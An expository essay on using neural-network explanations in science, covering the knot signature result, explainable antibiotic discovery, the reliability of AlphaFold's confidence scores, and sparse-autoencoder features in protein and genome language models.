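Critics of the cancer study treated an odd feature ranking as a reason to check the raw data. Some researchers plan such a check from the start. They treat an explanation of a network as a hypothesis about the world and test it by proof or experiment, so a wrong explanation does less harm. Two well-known examples come from knot theory and the search for antibiotics.

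### Predicting a knot's signature

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same however the string is moved, as long as it is not cut. Some invariants come from algebra and others from geometry, and few results connected the two kinds.

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for such a connection. Their algebraic invariant was the signature, a whole number calculated from a surface whose edge is the knot. One makes a symmetric table of how loops on the surface wind around each other, then subtracts the number of its negative eigenvalues from the number of positive ones.

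The geometric invariants describe the space around the knot. For hyperbolic knots, the kind they studied, this space has a natural geometry with definite lengths and angles. Close to the knot, a cross-section of this space is a flat surface that closes up like the skin of a doughnut. A curve called the meridian circles the string once, and another called the longitude runs along its whole length.

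| Quantity | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Volume, vol(*K*) | Size of the space around the knot *K*, which is finite in this geometry |
| Longitudinal translation, *λ* | Length of the longitude on the flat surface |
| Meridional translation, *μ* | Length of the meridian and its direction relative to the longitude, as a complex number |
| Injectivity radius, inj(*K*) | Small when the space contains a very short closed loop |

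*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021) reports that the mathematicians picked about a dozen geometric invariants and calculated them for 2.7 million knots. A network with three layers of 300 units then learned to predict each knot's signature from these invariants. It was right for 78% of knots, compared with about 25% for guessing, so there was some relationship between the invariants and the signature.

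To find out which inputs mattered, Davies and colleagues averaged the size of the gradient over the data:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here *L* measures the network's error on a knot *x*, and *rᵢ* is the score of invariant *i* over the whole collection *X*. *λ* and the two parts of *μ* had the three highest scores. A second network given only these three numbers was almost as accurate as the first. This was a good check on the attribution because it did not rely on gradients.

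The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \text{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

Re means the real part. Geometrically, a traveller on the flat surface leaves the meridian at a right angle and goes straight until she meets it again. Her path equals one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian, and that multiple is the slope. For instance, if *λ* is 6 and *μ* is 0.6 + 0.8*i*, the slope is 3.6. A plot showed that the signature is roughly half the slope. Half of 3.6 is 1.8, so the signature in this example would probably be 2, since a knot's signature is always even. According to Davis, the slope alone predicted the signature as accurately as all the original invariants together.

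### A bound that fitted the data and failed

Davies and colleagues first conjectured that there are constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

where *σ* is the signature. Several large datasets, sampled in different ways, supported this. But the mathematicians realised that one family of knots might break the rule. They generated about 36,000 of these knots and found counterexamples.

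The proof paper, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), traces the conjecture's failure to twisting. Twisting three parallel strands of a knot as a bundle changes the slope by about 9 per full turn but twice the signature by only about 8 on average, so the gap between them grows by about 1 per turn. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many turns there are, so with enough turns the gap exceeds any bound of the conjectured form.

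Heavy twisting also creates a very short loop around the strands, which makes the injectivity radius small. The theorem that the mathematicians eventually proved makes use of this:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

An injectivity radius of 0.5 multiplies the bound by 8, and one of 0.1 multiplies it by 1,000, so the bound allows a larger gap for twisted knots. The datasets show that *c* must be at least 0.23392, and Davies and colleagues think it may be no more than 0.3.

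People who understood knots discovered that the first conjecture was false by thinking about how to construct a counterexample. Neither the network's accuracy nor the attribution scores had revealed the error. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, because heavily twisted knots must have been rare or absent in the samples. The attribution scores helped somewhat in correcting the conjecture, since the injectivity radius was among the next most influential inputs, but nobody could have told from its score that the conjecture needed it. Other mathematicians can check the proof of the final theorem without knowing that a network was involved.

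### How much the attribution contributed

According to DeepMind (2021), the company behind the project, attribution guided the mathematician Marc Lackenby to the natural slope. Davis thinks deep learning played a small role in the knot result. He argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, because there were only a dozen inputs, three of them relevant, and a simple formula connected them to the signature. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) also plays down the attribution. He thinks it only saved computing time, because the researchers could have tried different combinations of inputs instead. There are 220 ways to choose three invariants from twelve, so trying them all on one machine, at three hours per network, would take almost four weeks, which is slow but possible.

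Attribution played a larger role in the project's second result. Any two suitable rearrangements of a list define a polynomial and a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Mathematicians had suspected for 40 years that the graph alone determines the polynomial, but some of the project's graphs had 362,880 points, too many for anyone to develop a feel for them. A network learned to predict the polynomials from the graphs, and attribution marked the parts of each graph that mattered most to its predictions. Arrows of one type, the extremal reflections, appeared in those parts more often than expected, although the network's input did not include the arrows' types.

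This surprised the mathematicians and led them to a way of splitting the graph into two parts. They proved that one particular split always gives the right polynomial. They also conjectured that every split of this kind does, and checked the conjecture on about three million graphs. A proof would settle the old question, but they had not found one when they published, and the knot conjecture had also agreed with large datasets before it failed.

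### Searching for antibiotics by substructure

Chemists can test whether a compound kills bacteria, but they cannot prove it. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Felix Wong and colleagues measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and on human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The networks predicted antibiotic activity and toxicity for 12,076,365 compounds.

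Wong and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to explain the most promising predictions. The search removes atoms and bonds from a molecule in many ways and runs the network on what remains, to find a small piece that still gets a high score for antibiotic activity by itself. They called such a piece a rationale. Compounds with the same rationale formed a possible new class of antibiotics.

They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in the classes suggested by rationales. Two compounds from one class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA), a strain that many antibiotics no longer kill, and reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold in mice with skin or thigh infections. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the class disrupts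 the proton gradient bacteria need across their membranes to produce energy, without substantially damaging human membranes.

A research briefing in *Nature*, *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), describes the rationales as substructures that "underlie" antibiotic activity. The search shows only that the network gives a fragment a high score. The network may treat the fragment differently inside a whole molecule, and the fragment may have nothing to do with how the compound kills bacteria. Testing the compound checks the network's prediction. To test the explanation, researchers must change the fragment, leave the rest of the molecule alone, and see whether the activity disappears.

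### Whether the explanations improved on the score

A ranking by score can also find new antibiotics. In a 2020 study by Stokes and colleagues, a network trained on 2,335 molecules scored more than 107 million others. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics* recounts that the researchers chose candidates by score, chemical structure and availability. Without explanations of the scores, they found halicin, which worked in mice, and eight other antibacterial compounds unlike known antibiotics.

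The best evidence that rationales add something is the higher share of active compounds in the classes chosen using them. But molecules with a high-scoring fragment may also tend to have high scores overall. Suppose that, with or without a rationale, 20% of compounds with very high scores are active and 5% of the rest are. If 80% of compounds with rationales have very high scores, but only 20% of those without do, then 17% of the first group and 8% of the second will be active. Rationales would then seem to double the success rate even though they gave no information beyond the score.

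A fair test would compare compounds that have rationales with compounds that don't, matching them on score and on how much they differ from known antibiotics. Without such a comparison, the search's success does not show that the explanations caused it. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* goes too far in treating the study as proof that drug discovery models can be interpretable.

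A clearer advantage of rationales is that chemists can use a shared fragment to choose which related compounds to buy or make next, whereas a score picks out only single compounds. Chemists might also spot a fault before testing and drop the whole class if they recognise that the fragment comes from a familiar family of antibiotics or reacts with almost anything.

### Duede's defence of opaque models

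Duede argues that opacity is harmless in research of this kind. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. An opaque model causes trouble if scientists present its output as a finding, because they cannot examine the reasons for it. If the output only suggests an idea, the model's opacity does not weaken the evidence scientists later gather by other means. Koskinen also sees no problem with models that only suggest hypotheses.

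Apart from the knots, Duede's main example is a network that predicts where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. It reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers compared its maps of likely aftershocks with known physical quantities and found that three of them, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. They did not need to know whether the network represented these quantities internally. Duede says the improved theory is justified because it fits physical principles, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old one. The last of these reasons is independent of the network only if the theory also predicts well for earthquakes that were not used to build or test the network. Otherwise, a leak in the data could make both the network and the theory look more accurate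 than they are.

His argument works best for the knot theorem, since a proof shows the theorem is true however the idea arose. It is weaker when the model's output also determines which ideas are tested.

### When the model chooses what to test

A laboratory that tests only high-scoring compounds will find the network's false alarms but not the antibiotics it missed. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the 12 million compounds is an antibiotic that the network wrongly scores low. About 1,200 would be missed, and testing 300 low-scoring compounds at random would have only a 3% chance of finding one. The missed compounds might share a feature that leads to wrongly low scores, such as belonging to a type of molecule that was rare in the network's training data. The search could then keep missing the same kind of antibiotic even if every published result were correct.

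Duede accepts that networks steer research in this way. He thinks a good record on held-out data is enough for deciding what to pursue, even if it would not justify a finding. This seems right when missing an idea does little harm. But if researchers retrain the network on the compounds it chose, or draw conclusions from them about antibiotics in general, its selection becomes part of the evidence. Explanations could then help researchers monitor the network, but only if they also explain low scores. Learning that a fragment lowered the scores of a whole family of molecules would give researchers something specific to test, which a random sample of rejected compounds would not.

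Expensive tests also make it harder to tell whether a network has failed. Suppose that a fifth of a sound network's candidates turn out to be active. A laboratory that tests 283 of them can expect about 57 successes and will soon notice if the network has failed. A laboratory that can afford only ten tests can expect two successes, and it will get none about 11% of the time even if the network is sound. After ten failures, it can still reject each compound on good evidence, but it learns much less about the network because the failures might be bad luck.

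When no test is possible, scientists must either abandon the output or treat it as a finding. Duede's defence does not cover findings. He gives the example of a network that predicts protein structures, whose outputs scientists treat as findings.

### Testing the explanation itself

An explanation can also mislead scientists about the phenomenon even when the model predicts accurately, because attribution methods may assign importance to features unrelated to the target, as Haufe and colleagues showed. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, therefore ask scientists to treat explanations as scientific hypotheses. An explanation meant to describe the world should predict the result of a further experiment that could count against it. Without such a test, they warn, the explanation may be no better than the "just-so stories" of evolutionary biology, in which someone can always invent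 a use for any trait.

A test is useful if the explanation and its rivals lead scientists to expect different results. Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis *H* explains a piece of evidence *E*, given what is already known:

$$\text{power}(E,H) = \frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \neg E)}$$

The measure runs from −1, where *H* would perfectly explain the absence of *E*, to 1, where it perfectly explains *E*. One of their examples is a network that Schuhmacher and colleagues trained in 2022 to recognise images of tissue containing tumours. A map showed which regions the network relied on. The natural hypothesis was that these regions were the tumours, and a rival hypothesis was that the network had picked out bright pixels. The researchers stained the tissue to locate the tumours independently, and the locations agreed with the map.

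Suppose the two hypotheses were equally likely at first, and the probability of agreement was 90% under the tumour hypothesis and 10% under its rival. Agreement then raises the probability of the tumour hypothesis to 90%, and disagreement would have lowered it to 10%. The explanatory power of the tumour hypothesis is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, and that of its rival is −0.8. If agreement had been equally likely under both hypotheses, both values would have been 0 and the staining would not have helped to decide between them.

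*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, 2025), which also deals with tissue images, takes a similar view. It describes an explanation as a conjecture that should be open to criticism and hard to vary, so that nobody can adjust it to fit whatever happens.

Boge and Mosig admit that the staining gave researchers information about the network rather than about cancer. They also discuss a network that recognises tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair. Its heat maps marked mucus-rich areas, which pathologists already associated with the defect. This fitted existing knowledge but yielded no new prediction, so it could not test the proposed mechanism.

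Their best case comes from pharmacology, where Feldmann and colleagues trained models in 2021 to distinguish compounds that act on two proteins, monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor, from those that act on only one. Shapley values repeatedly highlighted caffeine as a part of larger molecules that acted on both. The models misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained it, which suggests that the models relied on caffeine. The researchers then searched the literature and found a 2008 study in which a different set of caffeine derivatives acted on both proteins.

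Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left. The older study makes it less likely that this connection is an accident of the training data, but its molecules were caffeine with one kind of side chain attached, and the side chain may matter as much as the caffeine. The misclassified compounds also show that caffeine is not enough by itself, unless they act on the second protein and nobody has noticed. Boge and Mosig suggest testing the connection more directly by comparing a varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a group that do not.

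The same approach can refute an explanation. In the retracted cancer study, the ranking suggested that adrenal tumours contain traces of *Hepandensovirus*, but the raw counts were almost all zero, which was enough to reject this without an experiment.

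## AlphaFold: relying on confidence scores and experiments instead of explanations

AlphaFold, a series of neural networks from DeepMind, is the best-known source of predicted protein structures, which Duede's defence leaves out. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional structure, and its function largely depends on that structure. AlphaFold predicts the structure from the order of the residues. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, reports that AlphaFold had predicted over 200 million structures by 2024, while the Protein Data Bank, the main archive of experimental structures, held about 170,000 in 2020. Nobody knows a general principle of folding that would show whether a prediction is right, so scientists check AlphaFold with contests, confidence scores and experimental data.

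### Contests and confidence scores

The organisers of a contest called CASP give competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet published. The competitors submit predictions, which the organisers compare with the real structures. The main score is the percentage of residues within a set distance of their true positions, averaged over four distances from 1 to 8 ångströms (a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long). According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog sceptical of grand claims for AlphaFold, researchers regarded a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy, and AlphaFold 2 was the first program to reach it.

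Testing a network on unpublished protein structures prevents the simplest kind of data leakage, because the network cannot have trained on them. Tests on published structures lack this protection, and the review *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* warns that researchers often neglect the overlap between AlphaFold's training data and their test proteins.

A contest score describes a network's average performance, but a biologist needs to know about one protein. AlphaFold therefore gives every residue a confidence score, the pLDDT, which estimates how accurate the prediction is around that residue. The accuracy measure itself, the LDDT, compares distances between residues in the predicted and true structures:

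$$\mathrm{LDDT}_i = \frac{100}{4}\sum_{t \in \{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \frac{\text{neighbours of } i \text{ whose distance is wrong by less than } t \text{ Å}}{\text{all neighbours of } i}$$

The neighbours of residue *i* are the residues within 15 Å of it in the true structure. Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and the predicted distance is within 0.5 Å of the true distance for 14 of them, within 1 Å for 18, and within 2 Å for all 20. The shares within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å are then 70%, 90%, 100% and 100%, so the LDDT, which is their average, is 90.

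Calculating the LDDT requires the true structure. During training on known structures, one part of AlphaFold learned to predict the LDDT, and this prediction is the pLDDT. A pLDDT of 90 means that AlphaFold estimates an LDDT of about 90, not that the residue has a 90% chance of being in the right place. Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, give the usual bands: very high confidence from 90 up, high from 70 to 90, low from 50 to 70, and very low below 50.

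The pLDDT gives little information about how distant parts of a protein fit together. AlphaFold may predict two compact sections, or domains, correctly but get the angle between them wrong. A second score, the predicted aligned error (PAE), helps users assess relative positions. For every pair of residues, it estimates how many ångströms the first would be out of place if the predicted and true structures were aligned at the second. A large PAE between two domains means that their predicted relative position is unreliable, even if every residue has a high pLDDT.

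### Errors in confident predictions

DeepMind's own tests found that the pLDDT was too high about as often as too low, and that its correlation with the real LDDT was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in accuracy. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared predictions for 102 proteins with electron density maps, which show where the atoms in a crystal are. They calculated the maps from X-ray data with the help of AlphaFold predictions, but without the structures that experimenters had deposited in the archive, so any bias would have favoured AlphaFold. The deposited structures still matched the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions.

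They also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its deposited position:

| pLDDT | Median error | Share wrong by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Comparison: same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score is a good guide to which residues are more likely to be wrong, but many errors are in residues that scored above 90, because most of the sample did. Of 1,000 residues, 860 would score above 90, and 86 of those would be wrong by more than 2 Å. The other 140 would contain about 44 errors of that size. A user who checked only residues below 90 would therefore miss two thirds of the large errors.

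Part of this comes from how the structures were compared rather than from the pLDDT. Terwilliger and colleagues compared whole chains, so a slight bend in the middle of a protein shifts everything beyond it, even where the local structure is right. In a larger set of 215 proteins, the typical difference between the predicted and deposited structures was 1.0 Å. It fell to 0.4 Å after they corrected for gradual distortion, the same as the difference between two crystals of one protein after the same correction.

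AlphaFold's predictions are more troubling for side chains, the parts of residues that stick out from the chain. Drug designers need to know where these point. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of predicted side chains differed from the deposited structure, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the experimental data. For pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. Of the 733 residues that publications on these proteins singled out for discussion, 7% were also incompatible with the data, so errors were no less common among the residues that researchers considered important.

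These errors are subtle because the predictions look more convincing than the experimental structures. Only 0.2% of the predicted side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the deposited experimental structures.

### Invented helices and false order

AlphaFold 2 also produces structures that probably do not exist. Sarti and Cazals describe two recurring kinds: helices 100 to 300 residues long, often with sharp bends, and solenoids, in which the chain winds into a long coil of flat strands. Their pLDDT is often above 70. To detect these structures, Sarti and Cazals built a separate score based on how crowded each residue's surroundings are. They compare each residue with the 100 most similar examples in a set of 100,000 residues labelled plausible or implausible. The method requires only the finished structure, so it works without an explanation of the network. But some of the labels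 are wrong, and they could not measure the method's accuracy in the usual way.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, has a different problem because it uses diffusion, which starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step until a structure remains. Many proteins contain disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. A review titled *AlphaFold 3* explains that the network can treat this disorder as noise and turn it into false order. According to *The Disordome Paradigm*, AlphaFold 2 typically drew these regions as loose, floating loops, so users could recognise them at a glance. The false structures in AlphaFold 3 are easier to mistake for real ones, but their pLDDT is often well below 50, which can warn users who check the score.

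Confidence scores are not always reliable. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025) compared AlphaFold 3's pLDDT with experimental records of disorder in 72 proteins. The two disagreed for 32% of residues, and the researchers classed 22% of all residues as hallucinations. The 22% includes ordered regions that AlphaFold 3 treated as disordered, so it is not the rate of invented structure. The researchers attributed the other 10% to context. Some regions are disordered alone but fold when they bind to a partner, so a predicted structure can disagree with the record and still be right under some conditions.

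### Reliability in place of transparency

Someone who relies on AlphaFold because of this kind of testing can appeal to computational reliabilism, the position that a model's reliability can justify belief in its output. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations. By a reliable process they mean one that is right most of the time. Since nobody can survey every step of an opaque simulation, the evidence of reliability has to come from outside it. They list four sources:

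| Source | In a simulation | A counterpart for AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Does the program solve its equations, and do the results match the world? | CASP and density maps |
| Robustness | Do differently built models agree? | Comparison with other networks |
| Track record | Which techniques have worked or failed before? | Years of use by structural biologists |
| Expert knowledge | Are the assumptions and results reasonable? | Judging whether a fold is plausible |

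Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source of reliability by itself and validation a much stronger one. The subtle errors in side chains support this ranking, since an expert who judged by appearance would have missed them. Robustness is weaker for AlphaFold than for Durán and Formanek's main example, in which two very different simulations of an Italian epidemic agreed closely on when it would peak. Sarti and Cazals note that high-confidence AlphaFold 2 structures closely resemble those from another network, trRosetta, but both networks learned from the Protein Data Bank, so they may share errors.

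Durán and Formanek also require reasons to think each source is itself reliable, and they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. In practice, it often ends with a measurement that people already accept, such as a density map.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the position to machine learning and adds that a reliable system must tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases, so a good track record is not enough. Durán's example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify about 1,850 identity photographs as showing criminals or non-criminals. It was right about 95% of the time, yet Durán denies that this justified believing anyone to be a criminal, because criminality is a social and legal category that cannot be inferred from a face. He thinks that describing the network's workings would not have helped, though he grants that an explanation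 might have shown that the network ignored relevant information. Believing AlphaFold's predictions is easier to justify because experimenters can measure the structures it predicts.

He also counts acceptance by scientific communities as a sign of reliability. Song (2026) similarly attributes AlphaFold's reliability to its ties with other scientific products and communities. Acceptance is useful evidence when the people who accept a model also test it. Over a dozen studies reused the data from the retracted cancer paper, even though the data were unsound.

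### Whom scientists trust when they use AlphaFold

Koskinen would reply that science needs trust as well as reliability, and that nobody can answer for everything an opaque network learned in training. Jakob Ortmann uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample in *Of opaque oracles*. He argues that scientists need an opaque system to be reliable, but the trust they need is in the researchers who test it. They may rely on the network in a given context if experiments have convincingly established its reliability there and trustworthy people carried out the tests properly. Crystallographers can answer for their density maps, and contest organisers for keeping the structures secret, without knowing how AlphaFold reached a prediction.

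This is a good answer to the claim that essential opacity leaves nobody to trust. Testers can vouch that about 90% of residues with a pLDDT above 90 were within 2 Å of the deposited position in one sample, but they can't vouch for a particular residue in an untested protein. Koskinen might say that trust between colleagues provides this missing assurance. But a colleague's assurance about a single result can also be wrong, and Peters argues that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science done entirely by humans.

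Ortmann's condition about context matters most for monitoring. If testers tried the gull classifier only on clear days, they could honestly vouch for its accuracy in clear weather, but the ecologists would still be wrong to use it in fog.

### Whether the predictions are knowledge

Zakharova asks whether an untested prediction from AlphaFold can be scientific knowledge. She presents three claims that cannot all be true:

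1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that science already knows.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows the supporting principle or has any way to find it out.

Zakharova supports the first claim with scientific practice. In drug discovery, for example, researchers take structures from the database, design molecules to fit them, and test the molecules but not the structures. She supports the second by comparing the return of Halley's comet in 2061, which follows from known laws, with the forecasts of a guru who has a good record of predicting Nobel-winning discoveries. Nobody would call the guru's next forecast scientific knowledge. The third claim seems right because a black box that fell from the sky would not add to scientific knowledge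 if nobody could read it. But Zakharova gives up this claim, following the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that something can be known to science without being in any scientist's mind.

The first claim looks less secure for specific predictions. A prediction that a stretch of the chain forms a helix may be well supported even when the predicted direction of a side chain is not. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as hypotheses, and many users seem to agree. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6% of structural biologists usually or always trusted AlphaFold's results.

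Calling a prediction "knowledge" also doesn't reveal errors in it. If AlphaFold puts a side chain in the wrong place, molecules designed to fit around it may fail in the laboratory, but molecules fail for many reasons, so the researchers may never suspect the predicted structure.

Zakharova doubts that computational reliabilism can justify AlphaFold's new predictions, because nobody can validate a prediction against a structure that is still unknown. By itself, this objection would also count against thermometers, which are useful because people can calibrate them at known temperatures and then measure unknown ones. The objection is stronger when the new case differs from those used for calibration.

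### Proteins unlike those already checked

Suppose that 98% of the residues with a pLDDT above 90 in a test come from familiar kinds of protein and 2% from unfamiliar ones. Predictions are badly wrong for 10% of the familiar residues and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. The overall error rate is 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 40% = 10.6%. The published figure would look fine, but a biologist studying an unfamiliar protein would face an error rate almost four times as high.

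A study cited by Sarti and Cazals gives direct evidence that confidence can fail in this way. Changing only five residues, in ways that should make no biological difference, led AlphaFold 2 to predict drastically different structures with similar confidence. Terwilliger and colleagues' sample was also easier to predict than most proteins AlphaFold is used on. In it, 86% of residues had confidence scores above 90, compared with 36% in AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins. AlphaFold also does not account for many things that alter a protein in a cell, such as chemical modifications.

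Evidence from crystallography is encouraging. An X-ray experiment loses some of the information needed to calculate a density map, and crystallographers can often recover it by starting from a model that closely resembles the protein. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have worked as starting models where every model from the archive had failed, and for proteins with a new fold or an artificial design. A very inaccurate model would normally be useless for this, so each success is evidence that the prediction for an unfamiliar protein was not badly wrong. However, these successes do not show how often the predictions fail, and they cover only proteins that form crystals.

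An explanation would be most useful for proteins without such tests. It might show, for example, that a predicted helix depended almost entirely on a repeated pattern in the sequence, which would be a reason to doubt the helix even if its pLDDT was high. To learn how reliable this warning is, researchers would have to calibrate it as they do the pLDDT. They could take residues that score above 90 in proteins with known structures and check whether those with the suspicious explanation are wrong more often. If 30% of those were wrong, compared with 8% of the rest, the explanation would help find errors that the pLDDT misses. If the rates were equal, it would not help find errors, even if it described the network accurately.

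An explanation would also have to compete with simpler checks. A biologist can change a few unimportant residues, run AlphaFold again and see whether the predicted structure stays the same. She can also use a score like Sarti and Cazals's to look for implausible shapes, or measure the part of the protein that her conclusion depends on. The first two checks take little effort but can miss an error that looks plausible. The measurement is slow, and an explanation could be useful if it helped her choose which part to measure first.

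## Protein and genome language models: reading internal features

Explaining why AlphaFold predicted a doubtful helix would require describing what happens inside the network. Researchers have begun to do this for protein and genome language models, which learn by predicting hidden or upcoming letters in biological sequences. This newer approach describes a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, whereas feature attribution scores the model's inputs. Researchers can test a description by changing those numbers and seeing how the output changes.

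Concept tests also examine a middle layer, but only for concepts that someone has already named. In the newer approach, researchers first split a representation into parts and then try to interpret each part, which could in principle point to a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

### Splitting a representation into features

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a model that learned to fill in hidden amino acids. Each of its six layers represents every amino acid in a protein with 320 numbers, one per neuron. Single neurons are hard to interpret because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns. A network can store more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neuron values, which is called superposition.

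A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate these patterns. It converts a representation *x* into a longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, and *dᵢ* is the combination of neuron values that the feature stands for. Training adjusts *Wₑ*, the *dᵢ* and the constants *bₑ* and *b* to make this sum small:

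$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt representation. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and *λ* sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but stores three patterns: A as (1, 0), B as (−0.6, 0.8) and C as (−0.6, −0.8). At one amino acid, the neurons' values are (−1.2, 1.6). The first value alone doesn't identify the pattern, because either B or C at strength 2 would produce −1.2. An encoder multiplies the two values by the corresponding numbers in each pattern and adds the products, which gives −1.2 for A, 2 for B and −0.56 for C. ReLU changes the negative results to 0, leaving only B at strength 2, and twice B reproduces the original values exactly.

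Strengths of 1.2, 3 and 1 would also rebuild it exactly. But they add up to 5.2 instead of 2, so with *λ* = 0.1 the penalty is 0.52 instead of 0.2, and training favours the description that uses only B.

### Matching features to known biology

Simon and Zou trained autoencoders with 10,240 features for each layer of ESM-2, using five million proteins. To interpret the features, they compared them with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. They counted a feature as active wherever its value exceeded a threshold, and as matching an annotation if its F1 score was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

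Simon and Zou adjusted the F1 score because many features are narrower than the annotations. One feature marks just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a section of an enzyme that is hundreds of amino acids long. Everything it marks is correct, but it covers only 1.1% of the annotated amino acids, so its F1 score is about 0.02. They instead counted a domain as found if the feature marked any part of it, which raises the score to 1. This is reasonable for such a precise feature, but it makes the cut-off lenient. A feature that marks part of every domain passes with a score of 0.52 even if 65% of the amino acids it marks are outside those domains.

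By this measure, Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 matching features in a layer, covering up to 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons and 15 concepts. The feature count is uncertain because 2,548 would be a quarter of the dictionary, yet they also write that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features, and the review *From conservation scores to language models* gives 2,309. The comparison also favours the features because there are 32 times as many of them as neurons. The 46 neurons are about 14% of the 320 in a layer, not far below 20%. The wider range of concepts is better evidence that the autoencoder separated patterns that single neurons mix together.

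Some of the features' apparent errors were due to missing labels in the database. One feature responds to a conserved amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in another database, InterPro, which recorded a Nudix motif. They confirmed a missing label for a family of protein-cutting enzymes in the same way. A third feature suggested unrecorded binding sites in enzymes that attach sugars, but these still need validation.

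One question in an open review on PREreview is whether BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences, would have supplied the missing Nudix label anyway. InterPro already had the information, so the feature revealed a gap in one database rather than unknown biology.

### Changing a feature to see what follows

A feature can match an annotation without affecting the model's predictions. To test for an effect, Simon and Zou raised the values of features in ESM-2 and let the rest of the model run as usual. They used three features that respond to glycine when it appears at every third position, as it does in the protein collagen. In a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later, they raised these features only at the visible glycine. The model then gave glycine a higher probability both there and at the hidden position. When they raised features that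 respond to glycine in general, the prediction changed only at the edited position.

This is stronger evidence than a heat map can give, because the researchers changed one part of the computation and the result matched its proposed meaning. But they tested only a few similar sequences, and a repeating glycine is one of the simplest patterns in a protein. They describe extending the method to models such as AlphaFold as a crucial next step.

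### A virus feature in Evo 2

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues applied the method to a much larger model, a version of Evo 2 trained on 2.4 trillion letters of DNA. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on the model's 26th layer and describes it in *Interpreting Evo 2*. Instead of using a penalty, the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values in each batch of inputs and sets the others to zero.

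The researchers looked for features that were more active in stretches of DNA with a known property. They found features for genes, for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for common shapes in the proteins that the DNA encodes. The boundary features also marked these boundaries in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. This is only a modest test if the training data included elephants, which are close relatives of the mammoth.

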